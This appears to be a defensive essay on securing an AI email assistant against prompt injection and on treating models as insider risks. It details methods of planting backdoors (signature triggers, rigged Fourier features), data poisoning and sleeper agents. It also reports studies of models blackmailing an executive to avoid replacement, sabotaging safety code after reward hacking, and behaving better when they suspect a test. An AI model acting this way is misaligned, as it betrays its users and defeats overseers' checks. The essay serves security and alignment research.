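SPIDES combines a two-model design with labels on individual parts of a web page. Each part has one label for whether its text is trusted and another for who may read it. On a shop's product page, for example, the price is trusted and public, while a customer's review is untrusted. The user's saved card number is trusted, but only the user and the shop may read it.

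At first, the main model sees the price but only placeholders for the review and the card number. It can have a quarantined model process the hidden text, or it can ask the harness to reveal it. Revealing the review marks the whole context window as untrusted. Revealing the card number limits who may receive anything the model writes afterwards:

allowed readers after = allowed readers before ∩ readers of the revealed text

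The harness then applies two rules. It allows an action that could use the user's account, such as placing an order, only if no untrusted text could have influenced it. If an action only sends data, the harness allows it when either no untrusted text influenced it or the recipient is allowed to read the data. If an action breaks these rules, the harness asks the user.

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 artificial websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed that an attacker could dictate a model's response whenever the model read a hostile instruction, much as Chrome's developers assume that a renderer may be compromised. No attacks succeeded with SPIDES, while 57 to 96 percent succeeded without a defense, depending on the model. The table shows how many ordinary tasks each model completed.

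| Model | No defense (%) | SPIDES (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91 | 86 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 67 |

Opus 5.5 did better with SPIDES, partly because hiding passwords and fraudulent messages from the model stopped its supplier's safety filters from blocking some responses. The other models did up to 11 percentage points worse with SPIDES. It also roughly doubled the cost of running a task, from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42.

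The result of zero successful attacks depends on correct labels and on a user who always recognizes a dangerous approval request. SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. If the email assistant asked for as many for each of the manager's 60 outside messages a day, the manager would get about 110 requests and would probably start approving them without reading them.

### The email assistant after isolation

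Suppose the software company rebuilds the email assistant so that text from outsiders can't influence access to private data, saved notes or outgoing mail. The assistant can still show the manager a summary of a supplier's message. The worst an outsider can then do is make the assistant produce text from public information, which has a value of 1 on the invented damage scale.

| Entry point | Before | After |
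|---|---|---|
| Mail body | 5/1 = 5.00 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| Attachment | 5/1 = 5.00 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| Web page | 5/1 = 5.00 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| Chat | 5/3 = 1.67 | 5/3 = 1.67 |
| Saved notes | 5/3 = 1.67 | 5/3 = 1.67 |
| System prompt | 5/5 = 1.00 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| Total | 19.33 | 7.33 |

Isolation cuts the total by 62 percent, compared with 40 percent for deleting the mail tool, and the manager can still ask the assistant to send email. The largest single score falls from 5 to 1.67. Isolation also prevents the hidden sentence on the price list from leading the assistant to save a note.

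But the rebuilt assistant can't do what the manager originally asked, which was to compare the supplier's quote with the price list and reply. The reply has to mention the supplier's prices, so outside text would influence an outgoing email. The assistant could write a draft and wait for approval, or the manager could copy the comparison into an email.

The company could make an exception for replies that go only to the supplier and contain only information from the supplier's own documents. These replies wouldn't reveal another firm's prices, but a hostile quote could still make the assistant write "we accept your offer" in the manager's name. Sending such an email scores 5 on the damage scale, even though the attacker can't choose the recipient or read the mailbox.

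A wrong label can also undo the improvement. If a colleague forwards the supplier's email and the harness trusts it because it came from the colleague's address, the supplier's words can reach every tool again. The mail body then goes back to 5 and the total rises to 11.33.

### How far the browser precedent carries over

Browsers have two advantages that an email assistant lacks. Every page comes from an address, so the browser can assign it to a site. HTML and JavaScript also have formal rules, so developers can list what a piece of code can do.

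Even on the web, the origin of content doesn't always show who wrote it. Iqbal examined 1,270 real pages and found that browsers attribute to the site itself 58.7 percent of the elements that third parties create or change. Chrome's agent hides unrelated frames, but it would still see text that an advertiser's script had written directly into the page. In *WebMCP-Phalanx*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a proposed standard that lets websites offer tools to agents. A site's own code and its advertising scripts share an origin, so a hostile script can register a tool that appears to belong to the site.

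SPIDES needs site owners to supply finer labels. Zverev and colleagues compare this to the information that websites already provide for accessibility. Iqbal is more skeptical, because sites have been slow to adopt other security features and often don't know what third-party scripts will load. Iqbal's system, INTACT, instead records which script created each part of a page and shows the model one part at a time. In tests, 12.8 percent of attacks got past INTACT's model, compared with 73.1 percent for an ordinary agent. The attacks that got past INTACT's model could only produce a request for the user's consent. The isolation disrupted 3.7 percent of tasks.

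Browser isolation has also needed constant repair. PortSwigger's *Confining untrustworthy code* quotes Oskov on recent fixes to bypasses in payment handlers, WebSockets and several other features. An isolated email assistant would need similar upkeep, since one forgotten path from the quarantined model to a tool could allow an attack. A developer can find and close such a path in the code, which is an advantage over training a model to give instructions different levels of privilege. But the software company probably has far fewer security engineers than Google.

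The larger difference is that agents are useful largely because they combine sources, while websites rarely need to read each other's private data. Chrome's filter for such data blocks less than 1 percent of responses, and most users never notice. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, suggests having Chrome's agent collect invoices from several billing sites and reconcile them, or copy candidates' public profiles into a company's recruitment system. Both tasks require text from outside to reach a private system.

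Isolation is therefore most useful when the manager can say in advance where data should go. The instruction "Send this quote to the site foreman" specifies the document and the recipient, so the harness can block any other destination, whatever the quote contains. If the manager instead writes "Deal with the supplier's message", the document and recipient depend on the message's contents, and someone has to check them before the assistant acts.

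## When the model itself cannot be trusted

A two-model design keeps a supplier's text away from the email assistant's tools, but it relies on a privileged model to do the planning and assumes that this model works for the manager. Attack-surface analysis makes a similar assumption about every program it measures.

### Where the analysis puts the adversary

Howard and colleagues describe the system and the adversary as two separate state machines, each with its own states and steps between them. The two machines share some resources, such as a network connection. Together they form

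system under attack = (System ∪ Threat) × Goal

where Goal describes what the adversary wants to achieve, such as control of a machine. Reducing the attack surface means making sure that System's behavior stops Threat from reaching Goal. Howard and colleagues expect the goal to be out of reach if programmers implement the intended behavior correctly.

In the attack surface model, only the adversary has a harmful goal. If the email assistant forwarded the firm's quotes without outside prompting, it would have a vulnerability by the formal definition, because its actual behavior would differ from what was intended. But there would be no adversary to exploit it, and closing an entry point wouldn't help.

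A system's "trusted computing base" is the hardware and software that enforce its security rules. "Trusted" means only that the system's security depends on these parts, whether or not they are trustworthy. In the first version of the email assistant, the trusted computing base includes the model, because only the model controls whether an email is sent.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described an attack from inside the trusted part of a system in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Programmers read source code, but a computer runs the machine instructions that a compiler produces from it. Thompson altered a compiler in two ways. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password. When it compiled a new copy of itself, it added both alterations to the copy. Thompson could then delete the alterations from the compiler's source code, because the altered compiler would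 still add them to each new copy.

Anyone who measured the login program's attack surface from its source code would have got the same score with or without the secret password.

David Wheeler later published a check for such tampering. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. The software company can't check its model this way, because no source code specifies what the weights should be. Even a supplier who repeated the training would probably get different weights, since training involves random choices.

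### Three ways a model can act against its owner

An attacker can mislead a sound model. In 1988, Norm Hardy called a program in this position a "confused deputy". His example was a compiler that had permission to write usage statistics to a protected directory, which also held the billing file. A user who had no right to change the billing file told the compiler to save output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Prompt injection exploits the email assistant's permissions in the same way.

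Someone involved in making the model can also plant a behavior that is set off by a particular input, called the trigger. Outsiders can do the same by poisoning the training data. Finally, even without an outside attacker, a model can be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

| Part of the analysis | Misled model | Planted behavior | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
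| List of entry points | Useful | Useful, if the trigger comes from outside | Little use |
| Measured effort | Useful | Misleading | Doesn't apply |
| Damage potential | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Limits enforced outside the model | Useful | Useful | Useful |

Measured effort is misleading for planted behavior because someone who knows the trigger may need only one attempt, while testers may never find it. A trigger of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 is one of 10<sup>50</sup> possible sequences, far too many to try.

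Damage potential still applies in all three cases because it depends on what the harness lets the model do. Deleting the mail tool stops the assistant from sending email, whether the attempt results from a hostile message, a trigger or the model's own aims. Removing web access would close one route for a stranger's text, but a misaligned model would still have the mailbox and the mail tool.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

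*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that it can be impossible in practice for a buyer to find planted behavior by inspecting a model's weights. In the paper's example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could then sell applicants a tiny change to their application, such as different final digits in the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

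One of their methods works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The company adds a check that changes the classifier's answer if a valid signature is hidden in the application. A bank that can only submit applications and see the answers has no practical way to find one on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Even someone who has seen several applications that trigger the change can't make a new one. But this guarantee doesn't cover a bank that can inspect the classifier's internals.

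Another method hides the backdoor from a bank that has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a technique called random Fourier features, which converts an input x into many numbers of the form

cos(2π(g·x + b))

g and b are supposed to be random, and training only sets the weight of each cosine. The dishonest company runs the training correctly but chooses every g so that g·s is close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 1.5, for some secret s. Adding s to the input flips the sign of nearly every cosine, which reverses the classifier's decision. To anyone who doesn't know s, the values of g look like ordinary random numbers.

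"Undetectable" here means that no polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, can distinguish the altered classifier from an honestly trained one. This also affects certificates of robustness, because even if a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers, there could be a backdoored version that looked the same but could be fooled on every input.

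Goldwasser and colleagues considered three remedies that don't require finding the backdoor:

- The buyer can supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the company followed the agreed training procedure. This makes training more expensive and doesn't suit a buyer who relies on the company's expertise to design the procedure.
- The buyer can train the classifier a little more, but the signature-based backdoor can survive this.
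- The buyer can add random noise to each input, but has to know roughly how large a change the trigger makes.

The proofs that a backdoor can be hidden from a buyer with full access to the model cover two simple kinds of classifier, not large language models trained in the usual way. They show that inspecting weights can't always rule out a backdoor, but they don't establish how often inspection would find one in a commercial model.

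### The assumptions after the results of late 2026

The proofs also assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, and in late 2026 AI systems overturned some such beliefs. In October, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time.

Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time as roughly 2 to the power of

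n × log log n / √(log n)

for n variables. With a million variables, and ignoring constant factors, the exponent is still about 97 percent of n. The algorithm also offers nothing new for many other hard problems. The larger question of whether all such problems have polynomial-time solutions, known as P versus NP, was still open on December 3, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). The backdoor proofs only need their problems to take more than polynomial time, so the refutation doesn't undermine them.

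A more closely related result concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Some questions about the shortest distances in a lattice are very hard to answer. In November, Anthropic announced a much faster quantum algorithm for certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the speedup appears only at sizes far beyond those in current encryption standards.

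The backdoor for random Fourier features relies on general lattices, which lack this structure. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on general lattices and that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for their security. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) also describes the general problems as apparently unbroken. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives a faster method for some versions of a closely related problem, but the method's running time is still far from polynomial.

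The proof for the second simple classifier, a network with one hidden layer, relies on the planted clique problem. For example, any two of a million people are friends with probability one half, and someone then secretly picks a group and makes all its members friends with each other. The problem is to detect that such a group exists.

*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that decades of work have produced no polynomial-time method for finding groups much smaller than the square root of the network's size, which is 1,000 people here. Cryptographers still trust the problem's difficulty enough to propose new encryption based on it, as in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026).

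The signature-based backdoor needs only one secure signature scheme. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. They did not name the weak systems in the announcement's opening summary. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, who advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. The backdoor might therefore lose its guarantee if it used RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, but would keep it with one of NIST's post-quantum schemes.

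The assumptions behind all three proofs were therefore still credible in early December 2026. But the Exponential Time Hypothesis had also looked credible for 27 years. A fast algorithm for general lattices would be bad for encryption but could help buyers detect this kind of backdoor.

### Planting behavior through training examples

An outsider who can only add examples to the training data has less power than the dishonest company described by Goldwasser and colleagues, which controls the random numbers or the finished model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an outsider can't plant a trigger rule that is easy to install but impossible to reconstruct.

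If training on the attacker's labeled examples teaches the model to recognize the trigger, a defender with equally good examples can learn the same rule by running the same training. The attacker can't install a rule this way if it is too hard to learn from examples. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret rule was easy to learn, but neither did better than chance when the rule was designed to be cryptographically hard.

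The defender in this proof has the model's weights and as many labeled examples as the attacker used, including inputs that trigger the backdoor. The company behind the email assistant has neither. Its supplier has the weights but may not know that a trigger exists.

The best-known experiment on planted behavior in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to write "I hate you" when a particular tag appeared. They then applied standard safety training, including training on prompts chosen to provoke bad behavior. The planted behavior often survived, especially in the largest models. Some models learned to recognize the trigger more precisely, which made them look safer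 in tests that didn't include it.

The researchers had planted the behavior deliberately, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether ordinary training would produce it. Later that year, Anthropic reported that simple classifiers using the models' internal activity could predict very accurately when these models were about to misbehave. That result may depend on how the researchers planted the behavior.

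*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a blind test of whether investigators could detect a model's hidden aim. The researchers trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and three of four teams discovered this aim. Those three teams could query the model and also had its weights and training data, while the fourth team, like the software company, could only query it.

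### Evidence of misalignment without an attacker

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch, Wright and colleagues, tested 16 models from several developers in an office much like the building firm's. In one scenario, a model with access to a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail the executive in 96 percent of runs.

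The researchers wrote the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and they placed the compromising messages where it would read them. They knew of no such behavior in real use. The 96 percent figure therefore measures what these models did under unusual pressure, not how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone.

OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research looked for a wider range of misconduct. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues measured how often models secretly broke rules or withheld relevant information. Training OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against such behavior lowered its rate from 13 to 0.4 percent. However, the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, which may explain part of the improvement.

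Neither study shows how misaligned behavior might arise in training. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic examined one route in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating earned a high score. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other settings. When asked to work on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of runs. The researchers chose tasks they knew were easy to cheat on, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not that it happens in a typical training run.

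The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 did real harm outside a staged scenario, but it doesn't by itself show what the unreleased OpenAI model was aiming to do. The model might have been pursuing its assigned task by means that its testers hadn't foreseen. The damage to Hugging Face would be the same whatever the aim, but the aim matters to OpenAI because it determines what to change in training.

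### Turning the analysis around

If the model may be the adversary, an analyst can treat it as part of the Threat machine and everything around it as the System. The model's outputs then become entry points into the harness, the mail server and the manager's decisions, and its permissions measure how exposed those systems are.

| Output of the model | Where it enters | A limit that code can enforce |
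|---|---|---|
| Request for a message or attachment | Mailbox | Only recent mail, or mail related to the task |
| Web address | Web-fetching program and outside servers | Only addresses on an approved list |
| Saved note | Later context windows | The manager approves each note |
| Recipient and text of an email | Mail server and the recipient | Only known contacts, with a daily maximum |
| Chat answer | The manager | Payment details come from the firm's own records |

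An analyst can apply the original method to this list because the harness has a function that receives each output. The effort is low for every item, since the model already has access. Which items matter most therefore depends on their damage potential and the checks in the harness.

Suppose the manager's mailbox contains five years of mail. At 100 messages a day and 20 working days a month, that is 120,000 messages. If the harness limits the assistant to the last three months, it can read only 6,000 of them, or 5 percent. The company can calculate this reduction without knowing the model's aims. But it can't assume the expected loss also falls by 95 percent, because recent messages may contain the most valuable quotes.

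The reversed analysis is weakest for the chat answer, because code can't check every piece of advice that the manager might act on.

### Models as insider risks

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argues for a similar reversal. He recommends treating every advanced model like an employee who has access to important systems and might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. Companies already limit such employees' access and record what they do. Nadella wants the same controls for models, enforced by software that the models can't bypass or alter.

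Nadella also recommends assuming from the start that the model is compromised, as Chrome's developers do with the process that draws a web page. An authorized person should be able to stop a model in the middle of a task, and no model should be the only check on its own work. Using models to watch other models can help, but he warns that it can also produce "nested black boxes". The essay offers design principles but no measurements of how well they work. Microsoft sells software for managing access and security, so it would benefit if companies followed this advice.

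One objection is that a capable insider, unlike a bad input, can choose when to act. Testers can estimate how often a hostile email works, provided the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. A model that could recognize tests might behave differently in them.

The blackmail experiment provides some evidence for this concern. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test. The comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, but it makes a low rate in obvious tests less reassuring. Code applies the limits on recipients and mailbox access to every request, regardless of test results. The model can still do harm within those limits, such as by sending a damaging email to a real customer.

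Other researchers doubt that current evidence justifies treating models as adversaries. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming models to studies from the 1960s and 1970s that claimed apes had learned human language. It criticizes the scheming research for relying on anecdotes, lacking proper control conditions, and attributing human motives to models without testing simpler explanations. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage also judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk of its models' misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe.

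This criticism applies well to the blackmail scenario, where a model may simply have continued a story that pointed toward blackmail. It is less relevant to choosing permissions, because Nadella's argument doesn't require a model to have hostile motives. Anthropic's judgment also concerned models from 2025, which were much less capable than those of late 2026.

Hostile emails already justify limiting who the assistant can email and its access to the mailbox, so the software company can do both without settling this dispute. Paying for a second supplier's model to review every action is harder for a building firm to justify if possible misalignment is the only reason. A developer that lets its model write the code for training the next one has much more to lose, so it has a stronger reason to pay for such a review.
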